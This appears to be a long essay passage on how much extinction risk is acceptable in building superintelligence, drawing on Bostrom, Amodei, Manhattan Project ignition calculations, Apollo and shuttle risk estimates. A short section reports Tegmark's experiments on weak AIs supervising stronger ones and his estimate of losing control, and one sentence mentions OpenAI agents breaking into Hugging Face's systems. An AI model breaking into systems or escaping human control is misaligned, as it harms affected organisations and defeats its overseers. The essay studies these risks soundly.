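His simplest calculation considers only the life expectancy of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it would kill everyone was above 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

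Bostrom then considers delaying the launch of superintelligence for safety research. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. If the risk starts at 20% and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months, according to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, the launch would still have a nearly 19% chance of killing everyone.

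These delays are short partly because the model's death rate is too high. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people alive today are not close to death, so the constant rate greatly overstates how many would die during a brief delay. With the actual death rate, the eight-month delay becomes roughly ten years, and the risk at launch falls to 6% or 7%.

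More elaborate versions of the model often recommend moving quickly until a superintelligent system is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. Researchers could learn more from the finished system than from weaker ones, so a pause at that stage would improve safety most. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a company following this advice would have to pause just when it had the most to gain from continuing.

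### Whose lives, whose consent

Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Everyone now alive will die without a medical breakthrough, but humanity could continue for a very long time. Someone who cares only about their own survival should therefore accept more risk from AI than someone who cares about humanity. Binder (2021) made this point earlier in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. In that model, accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and selfish people should accept even more.

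Jones found that giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on what AI offers. The acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future people would live longer too. This second result assumes that nobody would ever find a way to lengthen life without AI. If medicine could achieve the same thing a century later, society would be risking its entire future to get the benefit sooner.

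In a reply to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, which he saw as one part of a fuller moral view. One critic expected people to quote the paper's calculation as a general argument for developing AI quickly anyway.

Even among people now alive, the best time to launch differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that the old, sick and poor have less to lose from an early launch, and that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence. A researcher who would become famous for building superintelligence faces the same danger as other people but has an extra reason to launch. Such a researcher could sincerely cite the benefits to the sick and still choose an earlier date than most sick people would.

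Patients normally decide for themselves whether to have surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom and Amodei, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects that most people, if offered a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse, would think the question mad. That is a guess, and people dying of cancer might answer differently. But Bostrom does calculate how people should feel about living longer without asking them.

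Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, rejects giving each person a veto but wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would be slow, and voters in one country could not consent for people in others. Still, if the argument for building superintelligence is that it would benefit everyone alive, those people are well placed to say how much the benefits are worth to them.

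Bostrom's strongest reply to people who want a pause is that it might drive development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban that nobody voted for. Computer chips could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI improved dangerously fast afterwards. Waiting might then forfeit the benefits or even increase the danger. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but anyone who uses them to justify a large risk of extinction needs to estimate how likely these outcomes are.

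### When a benefit makes a danger look smaller

The affect heuristic could lead people to underestimate a technology's danger because they like what it offers. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this with students in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They argued that very dangerous technologies tend to be useful in reality, because people do not usually tolerate great danger without some benefit. Yet people who rate a technology as useful also tend to rate it as safe.

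In one experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Some read only about benefits, such as nuclear power's independence from imported oil. On average, they then judged all three technologies less risky, although they had read nothing about safety. Students who read about nuclear power's safety record lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

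The texts moved the rating they targeted, risk or benefit, in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. Some students may also have reasoned sensibly. If they took "benefit to society" to mean benefit minus harm, learning that nuclear power was safe should have raised their rating of its benefit. It is harder to defend those who thought nuclear power safer because it replaces oil.

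In the other experiment, 54 students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. Some students had only about five seconds for each answer. Students who thought an item more beneficial tended to think it less risky, and the average correlation was stronger under time pressure (−0.37) than without it (−0.12). This suggests that people rely more on their feelings when they cannot stop to think. The finding applies only loosely to AI researchers, who usually have weeks to examine a model even if their company is in a hurry.

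Experts can show a similar pattern. In the 1990s, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked British toxicologists how good or bad various chemicals seemed, then how risky exposure to each would be at less than a hundredth of the level that would concern a regulator. The risk ratings should all have been low. Nearly all the toxicologists still rated the chemicals they disliked as riskier. Their dislike may have come from knowing what larger doses do, but that knowledge should have mattered little at such a small dose.

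Neither student experiment included questions about AI. A direct test would be to give AI researchers identical safety results for a new model, tell only half of them about diseases it might cure, and compare their estimates of the danger. It would also help to ask how much danger they would accept, because a promised cure could reasonably change that answer but should not change the estimate.

The public statements of AI leaders do not fit the simplest version of the affect heuristic. An enthusiast who relied on it would think AI both wonderful and safe, but Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases and also puts the chance that things go very badly at 25%. These views are compatible because, as Jones points out, AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. But someone who thinks AI in general is dangerous could still let their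 hopes bias their judgement of a particular model.

### Disease and the cost of a year

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that he felt the urgency of AI's benefits personally. He described his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and said he had survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years earlier. In November he added that he had started out as a biologist and moved into AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research.

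Medicine is the right benefit to emphasise under Jones's model, because longer lives justify far more risk than higher incomes do. The story of Amodei's father also shows the harm of delay, since a treatment that arrives a few years late can still help later patients but not those who have already died. Tens of millions of people die every year, so it would be unfair to dismiss this concern as mere emotion.

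But the story makes one side of the comparison much more vivid, because people can picture a particular man who died too soon but not a particular person whom an extra year of safety research would save. Counting the lives at stake on each side makes them easier to compare. If AI prevented every death in the world from the day of its release, which is far more than Amodei claims, a two-year delay would lead to about 124 million deaths. If the delay cut the chance of human extinction by five percentage points, it would save about 400 million lives on average. It would save more lives than it lost for any reduction above about 1.5 points.

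Amodei reached a compatible conclusion. In the September essay he argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could "greatly reduce" the risk, if developers used the time well. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His father's death did not lead him to demand the greatest possible speed, but his personal urgency may still have influenced how much delay he thought reasonable. The essay alone is not enough to establish this.

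### Whether the builders control the risk

In November Amodei also argued that the danger of building AI depends on how companies train and test their models, whether they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like throwing "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and said people could make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

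The risk from AI is not fixed. At Los Alamos, remote controls made plutonium experiments much safer for the people doing them, even though the physics stayed the same. Likewise, an estimate of AI's danger means little unless it specifies what precautions people will take. Someone who believed that nothing could change the odds would have no reason to do safety research.

However, a company that is able to reduce a risk may not do so. Suppose it thinks a careless project would have a 20% chance of disaster and a careful one 4%. It will accept no more than 10%, and it starts the project because it intends to be careful. If pressure from rivals then leads it to take precautions that remove only half of the 16 percentage points it could have avoided, the actual risk is 12%, which it would have refused at the outset.

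In Amodei's argument, "we" can also mean either humanity or a single company. Humanity might be able to make AI very safe, but a single company controls only its own models and has limited influence over everyone else's. He argues that Anthropic can set an example that other companies follow to compete for staff and customers. If they don't follow it, much of the danger remains despite Anthropic's careful choices.

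People also seem to accept more danger when they have chosen it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of different activities with their benefits, and estimated that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. Later researchers disputed his figure, and voluntary and involuntary risks differ in many other ways. But if he was even roughly right, AI developers and the public could agree on the chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to accept it, because the developers chose the work and can influence how it turns out, while most other people had no such choice and have no such influence.

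People can feel in control of things they cannot influence. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those whose ticket was chosen for them wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Some may have grown attached to the ticket they picked, so the price is an imperfect measure of how likely they thought they were to win. Unlike Langer's ticket holders, AI developers have real influence over their models, but they could overestimate it.

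William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the dice metaphor that Amodei rejects. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he predicts that as AI improves, companies will repeatedly have to gamble on whether their latest system has become truly dangerous. Amodei and Saunders can both be partly right, because developers can improve the odds before each release and still not know the result until afterwards. The risk then accumulates over repeated releases, as Häggström warns. A 2% risk might seem acceptable given AI's benefits, but a society that accepted it separately for each of 35 releases would have slightly more than a 50% chance of destroying itself.

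Belief in control can also change how people respond to bad news. People who think they can improve the odds may treat an alarming test result as another problem to solve, where people who think the odds are fixed would stop. Trying to solve the problem is often correct, since engineers regularly fix dangerous faults, but a person who regards every fault as fixable may never find a reason to give up. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he did not say in that passage what evidence would persuade it. He did call for slower development after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so his belief in control has not ruled out slowing down.

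## Estimating the chance of catastrophe and deciding what is acceptable

A company that promises to stop if its work becomes too dangerous needs an estimate of the danger and a limit to compare it with. Physicists on the atomic bomb project needed both in 1942, when one of them suggested that the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

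That summer J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered about eight physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. Edward Teller was already interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light atoms fuse and release far more energy. He asked whether the heat could also fuse nitrogen in the air.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Hans Bethe's account of what followed, from a 1991 interview with Horgan. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". He thought this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer too once he returned.

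Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when extreme heat makes them collide fast enough. The reaction that most worried the physicists turns two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and helium, and releases about two million times as much energy as burning a molecule of natural gas. If that energy stayed in the air, it could make neighbouring nuclei fuse, and the reaction would spread. But hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent enough for these X-rays to escape, so it cools. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away.

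Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in LA-602, a secret report dated August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered.

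Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy losses to gains the "safety factor". At a factor of 1, the reaction could just sustain itself. They found it "disquieting" that the factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures, above 100 billion degrees (quoted in Wiescher, *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*). But a real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. In a large enough ball of hot air, the X-rays would also take extra energy from the electrons they hit, through Compton scattering.

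A safety factor measures the margin before failure, not the probability of failure. A bridge that can carry 1.6 times its heaviest expected load will almost certainly stand, provided the engineer has not overlooked something. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought they might have overlooked something, and ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

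That support came after the bomb, in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge used a new accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and found that Teller and his colleagues had overestimated it. For security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, worked out what it would take for a bomb to ignite the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would have to be as powerful as 20 million megatons of TNT, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest ever exploded.

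### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. In a passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

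Bethe rejected Buck's account. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976. He told Horgan that Compton remained afraid because he had never seen Bethe's calculations. Philip Ball wondered in *Nautilus* how much of Buck's interview with Compton had taken place, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

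There are two other reasons to doubt the number. LA-602 contains a ratio of energy rates, and no obvious calculation converts that ratio into three in a million. It would be a strange coincidence if the estimated chance of destroying the world had been just below the limit Compton chose.

Bethe's certainty also deserves some doubt. *Time* reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", which is weaker than calling it impossible. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest chance of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the first atomic test had been riskier because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it sound safer than the atomic test. Daniel Ellsberg wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that Fermi had not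 accepted Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. But Bethe recalled that Fermi did not believe in the danger and took bets on the end of the world before the Trinity test only to relieve the tension.

James Conant, a senior administrator of the bomb project, watched the test and was stunned by how long the flash lasted. His first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility he had heard people joking about a few minutes earlier.

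Most likely, the theorists who had worked on the problem considered ignition practically impossible by July 1945, while some colleagues who had not checked it were less sure. Compton may still have had a limit in mind. If so, it was strict by the standards of AI developers, even though he was as committed to beating Germany as anyone. But if Buck can be trusted, Compton described this limit fourteen years after the test, when he knew the test had not caused a catastrophe.

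Compton also reportedly said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this rules out any risk, whereas a limit of three in a million allows a small one. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Someone who expected the bomb to shorten the war could easily have thought that worthwhile. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would never have been born, and it justifies the risk only if Compton was entitled to make that trade.

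### Who knew

Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists raised the danger with US civilian leaders. Adolf Hitler is the only head of government known to have heard of such a risk. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of the Earth becoming a glowing star, but he also joked about it. Germany held back from a large bomb programme for practical reasons, so his unease probably made little difference.

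Bethe (1946) wrote in the *Bulletin* in March that there had been much public discussion of whether bombs could ignite the air, and that people were now worried about the sea because the navy was planning tests in the Pacific. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to him that month about the underwater test. Bridgman admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if scientists seemed careless.

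*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) credits the scientists with assigning top people to a problem that other teams might have dismissed. Teller, the keenest advocate of a bigger bomb, first raised the alarm, and Oppenheimer took a train journey because of it, despite their sense of mission. This counts against the idea that people on a historic mission simply ignore warnings.

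Ord criticizes how the physicists checked their answer. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, so the possibility that the bomb would end the world got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary journal article. The physicists wanted the bomb to work, which could have made them too easy to reassure. A handful of people in one country decided on behalf of everyone that the checking was good enough.

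Secrecy made a public debate impossible, but Ord suggests that the project could still have asked a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping, and a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch. The separate analysis would have been especially useful because it might have caught something that Bethe and Teller had both missed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

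A calculation that puts the risk at zero can itself be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A flawed) × P(A flawed).

A safety report gives only the first probability on the right side of the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument holds. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. A reader who finds the argument solid might still allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the reader's overall estimate should be about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility of a mistake.

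Applied to the bomb, the formula shows how demanding a limit of three in a million would have been. Assume, as Bethe held, that ignition was impossible if his argument was sound. If there was a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the argument in 1945, the test met the limit only if the chance of ignition given a flaw was below 0.03%. If the chance of a flaw was 0.1%, the chance of ignition given a flaw could be as high as 0.3%. Nobody could have calculated either probability, but anyone who claimed the test met the limit was implicitly making a claim about both.

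Serious flaws occur in more than one in a million scientific papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% or 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. Physicists probably calculate more carefully than hospital staff, but their arguments are much longer. One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator near New York, took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of destroying the Earth was less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%.

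Part of the safety case for that collider turned out to be flawed. It relied on natural cosmic rays having caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected the argument and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Flaws like this usually won't hide a real danger, and this one didn't, but its discovery shows that experts can miss a flaw in a safety case.

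Physicists continued to quote tiny probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped assess the Large Hadron Collider at CERN in Geneva, spoke of a chance of disaster below one in 10^40. No single human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. CERN's written case was better than the number suggests because it combined three arguments, all of which would have to fail before the Earth was in danger. It held that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, which a black hole must do to be dangerous. If both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars still ruled out a fast-growing black hole.

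Critics could object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way it could, so dropping the pencil seems no more likely to cause a disaster than holding on to it. This answer is less help with new technologies, where people disagree about whether a proposed way of causing disaster is plausible. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own method. If there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

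### Castle Bravo

The 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo is their main example of a flawed argument by experts who knew the stakes. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equivalent to about 5 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only the lighter one, lithium-6, would contribute. But the explosion's fast neutrons also split the heavier lithium-7, which produced more fuel for fusion. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

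Ord argues that the physicists of 1945 should have wanted less than a 1% chance of a major error in their calculation of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nine years later, with more experience and more time, they made a major error on a related problem. He therefore doubts that they had managed the risk, even though the atmosphere did not ignite.

Castle Bravo is an imperfect guide to how likely an error was, because people remember it for having gone wrong, and many other predictions of bomb yields were good enough. Its yield calculation also relied on the optimistic assumption that lithium-7 would do nothing, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose the most dangerous assumption whenever they were unsure. Applying their policy to Castle Bravo would have caught the lithium mistake.

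The physicists were still at risk from any reaction they had not thought of. Wiescher and Langanke point out one that LA-602 omitted. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the amount in the atmosphere. This reaction could not have set the air on fire, but missing it was the same kind of oversight as the one at Castle Bravo, and the physicists could not have known in advance that theirs would be harmless.

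### Odds for the Moon

For each Apollo mission, NASA set a target of a 99% chance of success and a 99.9% chance that the crew would come home alive. Engineers used these targets to decide how reliable each part had to be, but NASA could never have confirmed by flying that it had met them. To be 95% confident that the risk to a crew was no more than one in a thousand, it would have needed about 3,000 flights without a death, and it sent only nine crews to the Moon. Shortly before Apollo 8, NASA's safety director, Jerome Lederer, pointed out that the spacecraft and rocket had 5.6 million parts, so about 5,600 would be defective even if 99.9% worked perfectly.

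Early in the Apollo programme, NASA asked General Electric to calculate the chance of landing people on the Moon and returning them safely. General Electric put it at less than 5%, according to a 1989 article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. They reported that NASA's administrator thought the numbers could do "irreparable harm" if they became public, and ended the work. NASA largely avoided such calculations until after it lost the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

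Six of Apollo's seven attempts to land succeeded. If each had had General Electric's 5% chance of success, the odds of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million, so that figure was far too low for the missions that flew. It may have been more accurate for the early designs, which NASA improved by adding backups, testing parts to destruction and rebuilding the spacecraft after the fatal fire of 1967. NASA's engineers could reasonably say that looking for ways the machine might fail did more good than arguing over a percentage.

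NASA's reaction is still hard to interpret. It may have dropped the calculation because it distrusted weak statistics or because it wanted to protect a historic mission from bad news. The reported worry about publicity suggests the second motive. If the method had been the only problem, NASA could have asked for a better one.

In private, people connected with Apollo spoke of risks far higher than one in a thousand. Apollo 8, in December 1968, was the first flight to take people to the Moon, and its crew depended on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit. Susan Borman, the commander's wife, asked Chris Kraft, NASA's head of flight operations, for an honest estimate of her husband's chances. Kraft suggested fifty-fifty. Bill Anders, one of the crew, put the chance that they would not return at about one in three.

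These were guesses, and neither the crew's safe return nor the eight lunar flights that followed could prove them wrong. If each flight had a 10% chance of killing its crew, there would still have been a 39% chance that all nine crews came home. Apollo's record is therefore compatible with a risk a hundred times higher than NASA's limit. Anders went anyway, which suggests an extraordinary tolerance for risk, but he was risking his own life and had made his own estimate.

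### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

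Feynman asked three engineers and their manager at the NASA centre responsible for the main engines to write down, without discussion, the chance that an engine failure would ruin a flight. Two engineers' answers worked out at about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him.

Shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two were lost with everyone aboard. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right. Two accidents are too few to estimate the true risk precisely, but they are enough to discredit the managers' figure. A later NASA study, which NPR reported in 2011, put the risk on the first few flights at about 1 in 9. By the last flights, engineers had fixed many of the faults, and the study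 put the risk at about 1 in 90.

A safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials defended their optimism by replying that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

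The managers treated a goal as if it were a measurement, which is different from accepting more risk. They may have had the same limit on acceptable risk as the engineers, but they had no real estimate to compare with it. Pride in human spaceflight could encourage this mistake, because people who expect the highest standards of themselves may assume that they have met them. Feynman also offered a more ordinary explanation, that NASA wanted to look perfect so that Congress would keep funding it. He considered it possible, too, that the managers sincerely believed their number and had hardly talked to their engineers.

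### A number for AI

Shuttle engineers could draw on thousands of earlier rockets, but the figures that AI developers give for catastrophe are personal judgements with no agreed method behind them. These figures often measure different things. Dario Amodei's 25% could include outcomes short of extinction, while Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction within a decade, so averaging them would not give a meaningful estimate.

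No public body has said what chance of an AI catastrophe would be acceptable, though regulators set such limits in other fields. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had numerical safety goals for nuclear power stations since 1986. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that want to release models to define for themselves which serious risks they consider acceptable.

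In May 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Max Tegmark, who had helped correct the collider argument, wanted AI companies to follow Compton's example by calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI. He said it was not enough for companies to feel good about their systems, and hoped that a figure agreed by several of them would create the political will for international safety rules. The newspaper explained that the name referred to Compton's calculation, and gave his odds as one in three million.

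As a first step, Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. They gave each model a skill rating like a chess player's. From the results, they estimated that supervision across a gap of 400 points would succeed about 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the game. Tegmark himself put the Compton constant above 90%.

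The experiments show that supervision gets harder as the gap grows. But inferring a loss of human control from a failed game requires many more assumptions, such as whether the stronger AI would want to escape and whether people would keep other safeguards. Results also varied widely across the four games, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on which task best resembles reality.

Critics reply that such numbers make guesses look precise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in 2024. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because there have been so many, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move. Neither kind of evidence exists for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters also cannot build a record of accuracy on an event that can happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded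 that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

The chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than the nuclear risk Compton described. Bethe's group had a well-tested theory of how nuclei behave, so they could deliberately exaggerate the danger and check whether the air would still cool. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a much more capable model would do. Even in the easier nuclear case, Compton's well-known figure was probably not calculated.

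*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough estimates. It argues that the engineers who worried about *Challenger* also lacked a large body of trials, and that risk managers often have to use disputed expert estimates. Refusing to estimate does not avoid the decision, because carrying on as before is also a choice. The paper adds that nobody can dismiss AI risk as speculation about tiny probabilities, since experts' estimates are far from tiny.

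A rough estimate of risk can be enough when it is far from the acceptable limit. A 10% chance of catastrophe is more than 30,000 times Compton's reported threshold, so a developer who believed that estimate and accepted that threshold would have to stop even if the estimate was a thousand times too high. Someone who would accept a 5% risk for the sake of longer lives, as some of Charles Jones's calculations allow, would need a far better estimate to make the same decision. Neither comparison will persuade a sceptic who thinks the true chance is close to zero.

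The flawed-argument formula barely changes an estimate of 10%, but it will matter much more if companies start publishing reassuringly low estimates. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-10,000 chance that its new model will cause a catastrophe. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's argument is badly flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is. The reviewer's estimate is then about 0.5%, fifty times the company's. Independent teams could lower that estimate by checking the argument or reaching the same answer in a different way, but a company that kept its calculations secret would be asking the public to accept the higher figure.

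## How warnings lose force inside organisations

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if the people who apply it hear warnings and take them seriously. NASA lost three crews, seventeen astronauts in total, between 1967 and 2003. Before each loss, people working on the programme had raised concerns, and investigators later recorded in unusual detail what happened to those concerns.

### The Apollo 1 fire

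In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, led a review of North American Aviation, the company building the spacecraft and one stage of the Moon rocket. NASA ordered the review because of the company's "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo required. Phillips sent his findings in a letter to the company's president that December. James Webb, the head of NASA, apparently did not know the report existed, according to an introduction to the letter in NASA's historical collection.

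Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American Aviation at the launch site in Florida, compiled long lists of complaints about careless work. According to *Moonport*, a history of the site, a quality-control expert whom Baron trusted concluded that Baron had plenty of complaints but no real proof of major deficiencies. The company announced on 5 January 1967 that it was dismissing Baron. On 24 January he invited a NASA inspector to his home and gave him a 57-page report.

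On 27 January a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which ordinary materials such as nylon netting burn fiercely. Investigators suspected an electrical fault but never found the exact source. The hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut.

The fire seemed to vindicate Phillips and Baron. Time reported that Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, conceded that North American had not always shown "sufficient dedication" to design or workmanship. But the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, in a note on a Senate memo about Phillips's report, judges that the report had little direct bearing on the disaster and mattered more as proof that NASA had failed to keep Congress informed.

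Hilliard Paige, a General Electric executive, came closer to predicting the fire. A few months before it, he had urged NASA not to take too much comfort from its record with pure oxygen, which sixteen Mercury and Gemini crews had used without a cabin fire. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, replied that NASA thought it could prevent a fire but would have problems if one started.

NASA was also in a hurry to keep a promise to reach the Moon by the end of the decade. George Mueller, its head of crewed spaceflight, argued that going slower would cost more because NASA would have to pay its workforce for longer. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he kept telling staff to do today's work and some of tomorrow's today, though he did not want them to sacrifice quality. Haste may explain some of the poor workmanship, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of a rescue team at the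 rehearsal. NASA did not class the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel, and having a team standing by would not have delayed the Moon landing.

### Damage that became normal

Each space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments to keep hot gas in. The second ring was a backup, and the designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

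In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at high pressure and found that the joints opened slightly, though the designers had expected them to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design as it was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and the shuttle first flew in 1981 with the joint largely unchanged.

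The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened next from documents and testimony.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring on the second flight | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint opened | Stopped listing the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
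| February 1984 | Gas had damaged main rings in two joints | Accepted the damage because a ring with a deeper cut had sealed in a laboratory |
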